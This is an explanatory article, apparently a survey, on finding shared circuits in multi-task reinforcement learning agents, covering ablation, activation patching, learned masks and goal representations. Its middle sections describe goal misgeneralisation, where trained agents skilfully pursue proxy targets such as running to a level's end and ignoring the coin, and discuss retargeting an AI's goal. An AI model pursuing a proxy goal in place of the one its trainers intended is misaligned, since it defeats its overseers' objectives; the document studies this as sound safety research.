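# Finding reusable circuits in reinforcement learning agents trained on several tasks

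## What it means for an agent to reuse a circuit

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Most agents today are neural networks, and researchers often train a single network on several tasks, hoping that what it learns on one will help with the others.

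A network trained on several tasks may use one mechanism for every task, a separate mechanism for each, or a mix of shared and separate mechanisms. An agent reuses a circuit when the same mechanism does the same job in two or more tasks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, look for reuse partly because it would make agents easier to understand and repair, and partly because it might reveal something about an agent's goals.

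### A running example

An agent moves around a small grid with walls, a red key and a blue key. It observes the whole grid and can step up, down, left or right. Two extra inputs, called the *task cue*, specify which key to fetch, with (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue. Touching either key ends the episode, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for the specified key and 0 for the other. This kind of cue is called "one-hot" because it has one slot per task and contains a single 1, with zeros elsewhere.

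The *policy* is the network, or the part of it, that turns observations into actions. It amounts to a table of probabilities $\pi(a \mid s, c)$: the chance of taking action $a$ when the grid looks like $s$ and the cue is $c$. Many agents also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come:

$$V(s,c) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a key the agent will reach four steps from now adds $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Some agents have no separate policy and instead learn $Q(s,a,c)$, the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ now. They then take the action with the highest value.

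When an agent has both a policy and a value function, the policy is called the *actor* and the value function the *critic*. Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, trained agents of this type on up to 21 Atari games at once. Researchers looking for circuits need to know which part they are examining, because the actor and critic can learn different things. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a coin in a platform game and found that its actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

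The key-fetcher is a *multi-task agent*, a single network that learns to earn reward on several tasks, together or in sequence. It's not obvious that its two tasks should share anything. A weight change that helps with the red key may hurt on the blue one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022) suspect that this kind of interference hurt performance on the harder tasks in a set of ten for a simulated robot arm. An ordinary network succeeded at picking up and placing an object 17.3% of the time, while their design, which uses the cue to keep tasks separate, succeeded 47.7% of the time. But a shared mechanism gets training data from every task that uses it, so it should learn faster and handle a wider range of inputs.

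Some multi-task agents get no cue telling them which task they are in. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated rat on four tasks, and it had to infer the current task from its camera.

### Subnetworks, circuits and the tools for finding them

A *subnetwork* is a subset of a network's weights or units, with the rest switched off or ignored. A *mask* specifies the subset with a set of on/off switches, one per weight or unit. The choice between weights and units matters. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) observe in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that units can be mere "wires", since signals for two tasks may run through the same unit while different weights do the computing.

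A subnetwork counts as a *circuit* once someone has shown, by intervening on it, that it carries out an identifiable part of the computation. For example, if 300 weights are enough for an agent to fetch a red key, they form a subnetwork, but this doesn't show what they compute. They would count as a circuit for getting around walls if changing them impaired that ability and left most of the agent's other behaviour intact.

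Researchers mostly use two interventions. *Ablation* disables a component, typically by setting its activity to zero or to its average, to see what fails. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another and measures how the output changes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) calls these runs the "recipient" and the "donor", respectively. In the key-fetcher, one could run the agent on the same grid with each cue, copy some units' activity from the red run into the blue run, and see where the agent goes.

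A *probe* is a weaker tool, a small classifier that the researcher trains to predict something from the network's activity, such as the colour of the key the agent is about to fetch. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

The evidence for a circuit, even a well-tested one, covers only the examples the researcher used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on 136 pairs of variants, each pair drawn from a single language task. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other, and fewer than half of the pairs transferred fully. The key-fetcher could easily use one mechanism for a red key in plain view and another for a red key behind a wall. A researcher comparing the red-key and blue-key circuits therefore also needs to compare red-key circuits found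 on different kinds of grid. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake a difference between grids for a difference between tasks.

### Four patterns that look like sharing

Suppose the key-fetcher does equally well with both cues, and much of the same network is active with either cue. At least four arrangements would produce both observations.

The clearest case of reuse is a *common core switched by the task cue*. The cue determines which key's position reaches a shared path-finder, which turns that position into steps. Ablating the path-finder would ruin the agent's performance on both tasks. Patching the position signal from a red run into a blue run would send the agent to the red key by a sensible route.

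The virtual rodent has something like this layout. Merel and colleagues gave it a recurrent "core" that feeds a stack of policy layers. Activity in the core differed sharply between tasks, while activity in the policy layers overlapped when the rodent made similar movements in different tasks. Silencing 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump, whereas silencing core units left the jump intact, though it sometimes missed its target. These results fit a task-specific part steering shared motor machinery, but the silencing experiments covered only one task and two trained copies of the agent, so the case for reuse across tasks rests mostly on similar activity. The designers also built in some of the division by training the core only to predict value and the policy layers to produce actions. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater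 Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) offers a second hint from a cued agent, in which most of the few task-specific weights lead out of the cue inputs.

The key-fetcher might instead have *separate modules*, one path-finder for red and another for blue. Ablating the red one would then leave blue-key performance unchanged. Ordinary training can produce this kind of duplication. Csordás and colleagues used supervised learning to train networks that took four numbers and added the first two and the last two, each modulo 100. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. One adder could in principle have handled both sums, but the networks learned two. Removing every weight that the first sum needed cut its accuracy to 20% in a feedforward network and 2% in a recurrent one, while accuracy on the second sum stayed at 94% and 100%. The key-fetcher's situation is similar if red and blue keys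 arrive on different input channels, although its two tasks share their outputs.

Separate modules can be mistaken for a shared circuit because they can be hard to spot. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), some recurrent networks trained on a set of short cognitive tasks looked thoroughly mixed when their units were examined one at a time, but removing particular combinations of units damaged one task and spared another. Similarly, a key-fetching agent in which every unit responds to both cues could still contain two path-finding circuits, each spread across the same units in different proportions.

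Tasks may also use *the same units at different activity levels*. A unit that signals "key to the left" might reach 0.9 under the red cue and 0.25 under the blue one. Whether that counts as sharing depends on what the later layers do with 0.25, which measurements of activity alone can't show. The result can also depend on an arbitrary threshold. Sharma and colleagues counted a unit as firing at a time step if the absolute value of its output was at least 0.3, and as firing for a game if it did so in at least 1% of time steps. By that rule, many units in their Atari agents fired for most of the six games tested. The hypothetical key unit would count as red-only, however much the blue task relied on it. Sharma and colleagues also switched units off one at a time and recorded the change in each game's score, which doesn't require a threshold.

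Iyer and colleagues built graded activity into their robot-arm network on purpose. Each unit in one layer computes

$$\hat{y} = (w^\top x + b)\,\sigma(d)$$

where $x$ is the ordinary input, $d$ is the unit's learned response to the task cue, and $\sigma$ squashes $d$ to a number between 0 and 1. The cue therefore turns each unit up or down. A further step keeps only the most active units and sets the rest to zero, and after it each task uses a largely different set of units. So the same layer shows graded sharing just before that step and something close to separate modules just after it. Where the researcher takes the measurement matters a good deal.

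Of these arrangements, *overlapping weights with no common function* is the most likely to mislead. The masks for the red and blue tasks may both contain the weights that carry wall positions into the network and those that drive the "step left" output, because any task on this grid with these four actions would need them. In a further experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained one network to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, depending on a one-hot cue. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. From this and the double-addition result, they concluded that weight sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks are.

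Neuron overlap can't establish whether two tasks are computed in a common way, even when the overlap is low. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied an instruction-tuned language model as it answered questions about shifting along a cycle, such as moving two days on from Wednesday or one month back from May. They found a separate set of neurons for each of seven kinds of cycle. For a typical pair of sets, the shared neurons made up only 12% of the two sets' combined neurons. They then disabled one set and patched in its activity from a different kind of question. This restored far more of the lost performance when the donor question called for the same shift than when it called for a different one, a gap of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Even if the computation is common, this isn't reuse in the strict sense, because the model uses different neurons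 for weekdays and for months.

### Where goals come in

Any of these patterns could apply to a circuit for finding paths, detecting walls or jumping. Reuse becomes a question about goals when the shared part concerns what the agent is pursuing. Researchers have not agreed on how to describe a goal inside a network, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes starting with the syntactic and semantic properties of goal representations. For experiments, an operational definition is more useful. A *goal representation* is internal information about what the agent is pursuing that the network uses to select actions and that redirects the agent's behaviour when changed.

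Each part of the definition excludes something. A probe may find "red" in the key-fetcher's activity simply because the cue contains it, but if nothing downstream uses that activity, it is not a goal representation. A patch that makes the agent bump into walls changes its behaviour without redirecting it to a different target. However, a plain copy of the cue, one layer into the network, would meet the definition. Finding that copy would be a limited success because the experimenter supplied the goal. A stronger result would be finding an internal state that can send the agent to a target for which no cue exists, such as a green key or an empty square.

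If the key-fetcher has one shared path-finder that reads a target position from one place, a researcher could look there to learn where the agent is heading and write in a new position to send it elsewhere. This is commonly called *retargeting*, which means changing an internal state or weight so that the agent competently pursues a different target. If the agent instead has separate sets of habits for red and blue, such as "cue red, red key on the left, step left", a researcher could strengthen one set or suppress the other. But there would be no target to read or overwrite, and nothing that could take the agent to a green key.

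A shared circuit suggests that an agent has a goal but doesn't prove it. The wall detector serves both tasks and holds no goal, and telling a goal from a set of reflexes takes further tests. A goal may also be spread across the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal representations in a cheese-seeking agent as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a language model steered an agent across a grid. The researchers patched in activity from runs where they had moved either the agent or its goal. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts, while patching all the layers together always did. The single-layer results suggest that no one layer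 holds the relevant information alone. The all-layer result is less informative, since replacing activity at every layer comes close to replacing the whole computation.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Looking for goals inside an agent is useful in practice because its behaviour in training may not reveal them. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong target. Suppose that the red key was always in the left half of the grid during training and the blue key in the right half. An agent that fetches red keys and an agent that searches the left half for any key would earn the same reward. If the keys were then swapped, the second agent would walk efficiently to the wrong one.

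Langosco and colleagues produced several real cases with agents trained on simple video games. In the platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third agent trained where keys were scarce and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys gained it nothing.

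One formal definition of goal misgeneralisation depends on whether the agent's path $\tau$ through the new setting looks more like goal pursuit or like the output of some arbitrary mechanism. The probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ averages over possible reward functions and assumes the agent pursues one of them, while $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ averages over policies without assuming a goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. If $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is larger, the agent has stopped being competent.

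The distinction affects how to repair the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward estimate. A better world model should fix incompetence, but it can make matters worse if the reward estimate is biased, because the agent then plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

Behaviour also doesn't settle which wrong goal an agent has learned. The coin agent might have learned "go right" or "go to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to favour the first. In a multi-task agent, how far such a fault spreads depends partly on whether the tasks share circuits. If the key-fetcher's two tasks share a core that detects "left half" instead of "red", the fault probably affects both tasks, and one correction might fix both. If the tasks use separate modules,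 each module would need its own inspection.

### Retargeting the search

The other, more ambitious motive is to set an AI system's goal directly. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) that good enough interpretability tools could make this possible. His plan, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that the system contains an internal concept of what we want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, and that it has developed a general-purpose search process, which takes a target as input and works out how to reach it. If both assumptions hold, we would find the concept and the search process, then set the concept as the search's target. In the key-fetcher, this would mean finding the network's code for "blue key" and the path-finder, then writing the code into the path-finder's target.

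Wentworth mainly claimed that the plan removes the inner alignment problem, which is getting a trained system to pursue the objective its trainers chose. Choosing a good objective is still as hard as before. He doubted that the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and he accepted that either of the plan's assumptions might fail.

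The sharpest dispute in the comments on the post is about the search process. One commenter argued that search takes more computation than rules of thumb, so training will favour systems that generate good plans by habit and search only a little among them. Another argued that the chess engine Stockfish relies on heuristics specialised for winning, which would become useless if its goal were to maximise its number of pawns, even though the search code would still run. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps to find a route between *any* two points in a maze. He also expected capable systems to use the same search process repeatedly on subproblems, which requires it to accept new targets.

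Both sides make claims about what training tends to produce, and these are easy to check in a multi-task agent. Wentworth's view predicts a common core with a target that can be set, while his critics' view predicts habits tied to each goal, perhaps with some shared knowledge of the walls. A result from a small grid wouldn't settle what happens in far more capable systems. One commenter in the thread makes roughly this point, arguing that specialised systems may well lack general search but the dangerous ones will be general.

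### A small literature

Few people have looked inside multi-task agents. Iyer and colleagues examined which units each task used in an agent with a one-hot cue, but they had designed the network to form subnetworks and displayed only 64 of the layer's 2,800 units. Four years later, in April 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work on the internal structure of multi-task agents that receive a context cue, which slightly overstates the gap. The Atari and virtual-rodent studies are older than both, but the rodent had no cue and the Atari study describes none. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from agents with a single task, or from language models, robot policies and recurrent networks that learned in other ways. Their methods carry over fairly well, but their findings about how much networks share are a weaker guide, since the double-addition experiment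 suggests that even the arrangement of inputs and outputs can change the result.

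## Choosing the agent, the tasks and the training schedule

The choices researchers make before training determine much of what they can later find inside the agent. For example, an agent trained to fetch keys and given a task cue will contain something that depends on the cue. Two agents that start as copies of one network will still share most of their internal mechanisms after further training. Researchers have used five main arrangements: an explicit task cue, several visible targets with no cue, a reward that alternates with no cue, tasks in sequence, and copies of one agent fine-tuned on different rewards. Each encourages a different kind of sharing and prevents researchers from drawing certain conclusions.

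### Giving the agent a cue

With a cue, one set of weights has to produce both behaviours on the same grid. The simplest solution is often a single path-finding circuit that uses the cue to select the target key, so this setup favours a shared circuit. It also makes intervention easier, because the researcher can change the cue and leave everything else alone. But it can't show that the agent inferred the task by itself.

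A one-hot cue also makes new tasks a poor test for shared circuits. In *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring*, Laux, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained cued agents in a small grid world to reach an object of a given colour. They used four colours for training and held out two. On the held-out colours, performance never rose above its starting level. The input slots for those colours were zero throughout training, so the weights leading out of them never received a learning signal. Even an agent with a perfect general path-finder could not have interpreted the new cue, so the result isn't evidence against a shared path-finder.

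### Visible targets, successive tasks and fine-tuned copies

Some environments show several targets at once and let the agent choose. In Heist, a maze game where keys open locks on the way to a gem, the agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. Visible targets encourage the agent to learn shared navigation and a fixed order of preference among the targets. But the target tends to change only when the scene does. For example, the blue key vanishes just as the agent turns towards the green one. A unit that tracks whether the blue key is present would then look the same as a unit that tracks whether the agent is pursuing it, so a change in a unit's activity isn't enough to show that the goal has changed.

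Training the agent on the red key first and the blue key afterwards encourages it to reuse circuits from the first task in the second. It also leaves behind some of what the agent learned for the red key. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that values learned in a first stage of maze training persisted after a second. Overlap between the two tasks' circuits therefore doesn't show that the agent needs the shared part for the blue key.

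One option is to fine-tune copies of one agent on different rewards, as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* does in the survival game Craftax. The copies start with the same circuits, so heavy overlap is expected and the differences between them are more informative. Since no copy has to perform both tasks, comparing them can't show that a single agent holds two goals or switches between them.

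### Alternating the reward

An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024 switched the reward back and forth without telling the agent. Its author wanted to look for a goal inside a small agent and then edit that goal.

The agent moved around a 4×4 grid with three keys and an obstacle that moved at random. One key was always purple, one was always blue, and the third was some other colour. In the purple phases, picking up the purple key gave a reward close to 1, slightly less if the agent was slow, and picking up any other key gave 0.1. The blue phases reversed the roles of purple and blue. Touching any key ended the episode, hitting the obstacle gave a reward of −1, and running out of time gave 0. The agent saw a 5×5 window of cells in front of it, and each new episode shuffled the positions.

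The actor and critic were separate, fully connected networks with 128 units per hidden layer. They learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In each rollout, the agent collected 512 steps from each of 32 parallel copies of the environment, then trained on that batch in eight passes, with four weight updates per pass. The reward switched every 15 rollouts, so each phase contained about 246,000 steps of experience and 480 weight updates.

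The agent did well on both rewards, with average returns generally reaching 0.9 to 0.95 by the end of each phase after an initial learning period. Each time training switched back to a colour, the return for that colour started low and then climbed. Results were similar across all ten random seeds. Some seeds got worse for a while after learning both tasks, but nearly all of them recovered within a few phases. Reaching these returns took some tuning, including larger batches and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

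The author inferred that some internal structure survives each switch and helps with both rewards, and guessed that the actor has a modular goal representation. The first inference is sound, because the agent needed more than 15 rollouts to reach 0.9 on either reward early in training and fewer later. But the surviving structure could be for obstacle avoidance and path-finding, which the agent needs for both rewards, rather than a modular goal representation.

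The guess about a modular goal is much weaker, because the weights were still being trained. The actor had no cue and no memory, so a frozen checkpoint has only one policy for any given view of the grid and can't switch from fetching blue to fetching purple when the view is the same. The training algorithm made that switch, and it could alter any weight in the network 480 times per phase.

Fast relearning of a few weights would explain the returns just as well, and those weights needn't represent a goal. Suppose each of the 25 visible cells has one input slot for blue and one for purple, and each slot feeds 128 units. That makes 6,400 weights for the two colours together. Swapping the blue and purple weights would turn an expert blue-fetcher into an equally expert purple-fetcher without changing anything deeper in the network, because the network would respond to purple exactly as it used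 to respond to blue. The return curves are also consistent with what the author hoped for, which is that the agent has a compact setting for "which colour" in a later layer.

### When switching does produce modules

The expectation that changing goals will produce modules comes from simulated evolution. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes logic circuits that evolved under a goal that switched every 20 generations between "(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)" and the same expression with OR in place of AND. (XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.) The circuits typically evolved two XOR modules and a third module that combined their outputs, and rewiring a few connections was enough to adapt to each switch. Under a constant goal, evolution typically found a slightly smaller circuit with no clear modules.

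Their solvable model shows why. A 2×2 matrix $A$ turns two inputs into two outputs, and its fitness falls with the error and, slightly, with the sum of its squared entries. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). With a very small penalty on the entries, the best matrices are approximately

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{both}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

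for goal 1 alone, goal 2 alone and the two in alternation. The squared entries of $A_1$ and $A_2$ sum to 1, while those of $A_{\text{both}}$ sum to 2. A constant goal therefore favours the cheaper matrix, which mixes the inputs. Alternation favours the modular one, because it alone satisfies both goals.

The two key rewards don't fit this model well. $A_{\text{both}}$ can stay the same when the goal changes, but the key agent must change because no fixed setting of it can satisfy both rewards. The logic circuits are a closer match, since they also need rewiring at each switch. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, even in evolved networks the effect appears only at certain switching frequencies, and it can fail in other types of network.

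For networks that learn by gradient descent, the most relevant comparison is Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. They used supervised learning on two tasks that alternated in blocks, with no cue. The network's output was

$$y = c_1 W_1 x + c_2 W_2 x$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and the numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$, called gates, control how much each contributes. Training adjusted all four. In one version the gates learned much faster than the weights, and a penalty kept them positive and bounded. Each matrix came to specialise in one task, and the gates switched between them. The other version had neither feature, and it overwrote both matrices in every block.

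Both versions reached low error in the early blocks, so a high score at the end of each phase, the main evidence from the key experiment, doesn't distinguish modules from overwriting. But the modular network adapted faster with each switch, while the other slowed down. The key agent had weight decay but no fast gates, so this model gives little reason to expect modules in it, though results from small linear networks may not carry over to PPO.

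A better test of the key agent would be to count the rollouts it needs to get back to 0.9 in each successive phase. If that number kept falling, it would support a reusable switch, but the network could also have become tuned to swapping these two colours. Introducing a yellow reward would help to distinguish the two explanations. Another test would be to start from a blue checkpoint, freeze all but a small set of weights and train on the purple reward, then repeat this with random sets of the same size. The author planned to search the saved checkpoints for goal representations and edit one so that the agent fetched a colour it had never trained on. No follow-up seems to have appeared.

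Alternating between rewards is still a reasonable way to train agents for this kind of research, although it can't show that one fixed network holds both goals. It encourages the network to keep what is useful for both rewards, and the checkpoints before and after a switch are natural to compare.

### Varying the target and the skill separately

Under any training schedule, if two features of the tasks always occur together, it is hard to tell which one a circuit is for. Suppose the red key is always behind a wall and the blue key is always behind a crate that the agent must push out of the way. A circuit that only the red task uses might be for red keys or for walls. Crossing the two factors, so that each key appears behind a wall in some layouts and behind a crate in others, solves this and gives four tasks. The cue specifies only the key's colour, and the layout determines which skill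 the agent needs.

Now disable one component at a time and record how far the success rate falls. These are invented numbers for four idealised components:

| What the component does | Red, wall | Red, crate | Blue, wall | Blue, crate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects red as the target | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds a way round walls | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Drives the four moves | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
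| Stores a habit for red keys behind walls | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who had only the "red, wall" and "blue, crate" tasks would see the same result for three of these four components, a fall of 0.8 on the first task and 0 on the second. With two wall tasks, the wall circuit would look identical to the general movement machinery. Every row is different when all four tasks are used.

Real components will give messier rows, so it helps to reduce each row to a few numbers. Write $d_{RW}$ for the fall on "red, wall", and so on. The effect of the target and the interaction between target and skill are

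$$T=\tfrac12\left[(d_{RW}+d_{RC})-(d_{BW}+d_{BC})\right],\qquad I=d_{RW}-d_{RC}-d_{BW}+d_{BC}$$

The component that selects red has $T=0.8$ and $I=0$. The wall circuit has zero for both, but its skill effect, calculated by swapping target and skill in the formula for $T$, is 0.8. The stored habit has $I=0.8$, which suggests it serves only one combination. The grid also allows a test of recombination, in which the agent trains on three of the tasks and then attempts the fourth. Both colour cues appear in training, so this test avoids the untrained input slots that spoiled the test with held-out colours.

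Published task sets come close to this design. Brown and Young built 12 objects from three colours and four shapes. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, combines reaching, pushing and grasping with different objects, though not in every pairing.

Object positions need the same care as colours. Yu and colleagues vary where objects appear because an agent could otherwise memorise that anything in a certain spot is a door. Laux and colleagues also randomised positions, but only within an area reserved for each colour. Their agent could do well by learning which area went with which cue, so a circuit that seemed to encode "red" might encode a location instead. Yu and colleagues also point out that rewards should be on similar scales, or training will favour the tasks with larger rewards.

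### Modules that a designer builds in

Some agents are designed with modules. To stop tasks from interfering with each other, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, divided the policy into layers of modules. The deeper of their two versions had four layers with four modules each. A second network, the router, read the current state and a one-hot code for the task, and set the strength of each connection between modules in neighbouring layers. On the 50 Meta-World tasks, the success rate was nearly double that of ordinary multi-task networks.

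Yang and colleagues also found pairs of tasks with similar routes through the modules. This is evidence of sharing within their architecture, but they had fixed the number of modules and the boundaries between them, so it can't show that an ordinary network would divide itself up the same way. A shared route also doesn't show what each module computes.

A subtler way to encourage modularity is to add a penalty during training. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave every unit a position on a plane and penalised long connections more than short ones. One of their agents had to reach a specified one of two keys on a 4×4 grid. As the penalty increased, its policy separated into one module for moving left and right and another for moving up and down, while its return fell moderately. Both modules took the identity of the target key as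 input at every penalty strength.

So even with a penalty that encouraged the network to split into modules, this agent did not develop one per key. Its observations probably contributed, since they gave each object's coordinates relative to the agent, which makes the two directions easy to separate. Because the researchers didn't specify where the network should split, the result is more informative than a route through ready-made modules. But it isn't evidence of what happens without a penalty. That requires a network trained in the ordinary way, like the one in which Csordás and colleagues found two separate adders.

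### Controls

Before looking for circuits, a researcher should check that the agent performs *each* task well. An agent that ignored its cue and always took the nearer key would earn about 0.5 on both tasks and use exactly the same mechanism for both. The researcher could detect this by showing the agent the same grid with each cue in turn. Liu and colleagues had a related problem in their underwater simulator, where the full network had learned a mediocre policy that performed about equally on every task. Their pruned subnetworks did roughly as well as the full network, but this is weak evidence that they contain the mechanism for the task, because the full network had little skill to lose.

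Single-task agents with the same architecture show what each task requires when sharing is impossible, and whether joint training helps at all. In the grid world of Laux and colleagues, single-task experts needed fewer steps to learn than the cued agent, and when positions were randomised they finished with better scores on the training tasks. This result fits poorly with the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that shared weights probably made learning more efficient. If a single-task agent fails, the problem may be the task itself, which is why Yu and colleagues designed rewards that made every task solvable on its own. Two single-task agents trained on the same task from different seeds show how much networks vary for reasons other than the task.

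The multi-task agent should also be trained with several seeds, since even a thousand episodes from one trained network only provide evidence about that network. Laux and colleagues used ten seeds in their grid world and reported the mean of the middle half of the results, which keeps a few extreme runs from dominating. For circuits, it's better to show the results for every seed, because an average wouldn't describe any of the agents if half of them shared a path-finder and half built two.

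The remaining control is an untrained network of the same shape, with random weights. Liu and colleagues cite work in which pruning alone uncovered accurate subnetworks in randomly weighted networks, so a search for a subnetwork can partly create the ability it seems to find. Running the same search on the untrained network, with the same data and settings, shows how much performance and overlap the search can produce without a learned circuit.

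## Extracting a subnetwork for each task with learned masks

One direct way to look for shared parts is to find a subnetwork that is sufficient for each task and compare the subnetworks. Trying every subnetwork is infeasible, since even 100 weights have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Researchers instead use gradient descent, which also trains the network itself, to learn a mask that selects which weights to keep.

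### How the training works

The researcher freezes the trained network and attaches a trainable number, called a logit, to each weight. The logit $l_i$ for weight $w_i$ determines a probability $p_i$ and an on/off switch $m_i$:

$$p_i=\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}},\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_i>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The network then runs with $w_i m_i$ in place of $w_i$. A positive logit keeps the weight and a negative one removes it. Each $m_i$ must be 0 or 1 because fractional values could rescale the weights, which might create a new function instead of revealing one the network already had.

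Unfortunately, gradient descent can't train a hard switch. A tiny change in the logit almost never flips it, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. The *straight-through estimator* gets round this by using the hard switch to compute the network's output and the smooth sigmoid to compute the gradient. The effective weight is

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left([m_i-\sigma(l_i)]_{\text{stop}}+\sigma(l_i)\right)$$

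where "stop" means that the term in square brackets counts as a constant during differentiation. The two sigmoids cancel, so the value is just $w_i m_i$, but the slope with respect to the logit is $w_i\,\sigma'(l_i)$ instead of zero.

Training adjusts the logits to minimise the output error plus a penalty on the size of the mask. For an agent that learns Q-values, Liu and colleagues used

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[(Q-Q_{\text{masked}})^2\right]+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(l_i)$$

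The average runs over states paired with the cue for one task. Repeating the procedure with each cue gives one mask per task.

The gradient for a single logit shows what the penalty does. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the output error with respect to the effective weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i}=\sigma'(l_i)\,(w_i g_i+\lambda)$$

$-w_i g_i$ is a rough estimate of how much the error would rise if the weight were removed. The logit goes up when this estimate is larger than $\lambda$ and down when it is smaller, so $\lambda$ effectively sets how much a weight must reduce the error to be kept.

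Suppose a weight of 0.8 in the key-fetcher connects the "red" slot of the task cue to a hidden unit, and its logit is 0.2. Then $p=0.55$ and the weight is on. Suppose also that $\lambda=0.01$ and each training step subtracts the gradient from the logit. If $g=-0.05$ on the red task, removing the weight would raise the error by about 0.04, four times the penalty for keeping it. The gradient is $0.2475\times(-0.04+0.01)\approx-0.0074$, so the logit rises to about 0.207 and the weight stays on.

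On the blue task, the red slot always contains 0, so the weight can't affect the output. This means $g=0$ and only the penalty acts. The logit falls by about 0.0025 per step, and the weight switches off after about 80 steps. The weight therefore ends up in the red mask but not the blue one. The same should happen to any useful weight that leads out of a one-hot cue, no matter what the rest of the network has learned.

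### Choosing the penalty

With $\lambda=0.1$, the same weight would also drop out of the red mask after about 14 steps if $g$ stayed the same. A high penalty can therefore remove weights that the task needs. A low penalty keeps weights that the task barely uses, and because these end up in every mask, the tasks seem to share more than they do.

Csordás and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty by training a mask on all the tasks together. The penalty is raised until performance starts to drop, then lowered until the masked network recovers, for example to 95% of the original performance. The resulting value is used for the individual tasks. They found that the exact value mattered little and that the same value worked well for networks of different sizes. Network size mattered more, because networks too small for their tasks tend to share more weights.

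Redundancy causes the opposite error. If the key-fetcher has two interchangeable copies of its path-finder, the penalty favours keeping only one, and the red and blue masks may keep different copies. The tasks would then appear to use separate modules, even though either copy could serve both.

### Where the method came from

Pruning researchers were already learning masks to shrink networks when Csordás and colleagues adapted them to find modules by function. Their masks are random during training. Each weight's switch is on when $s_i>0.5$, where

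$$s_i=\sigma\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. This looks complicated, but it simply turns the weight on with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, whatever the value of $\tau$. A logit of 0.2 keeps the weight in 55% of samples. The network therefore has to cope without its doubtful weights almost half the time, and in practice most of the probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1.

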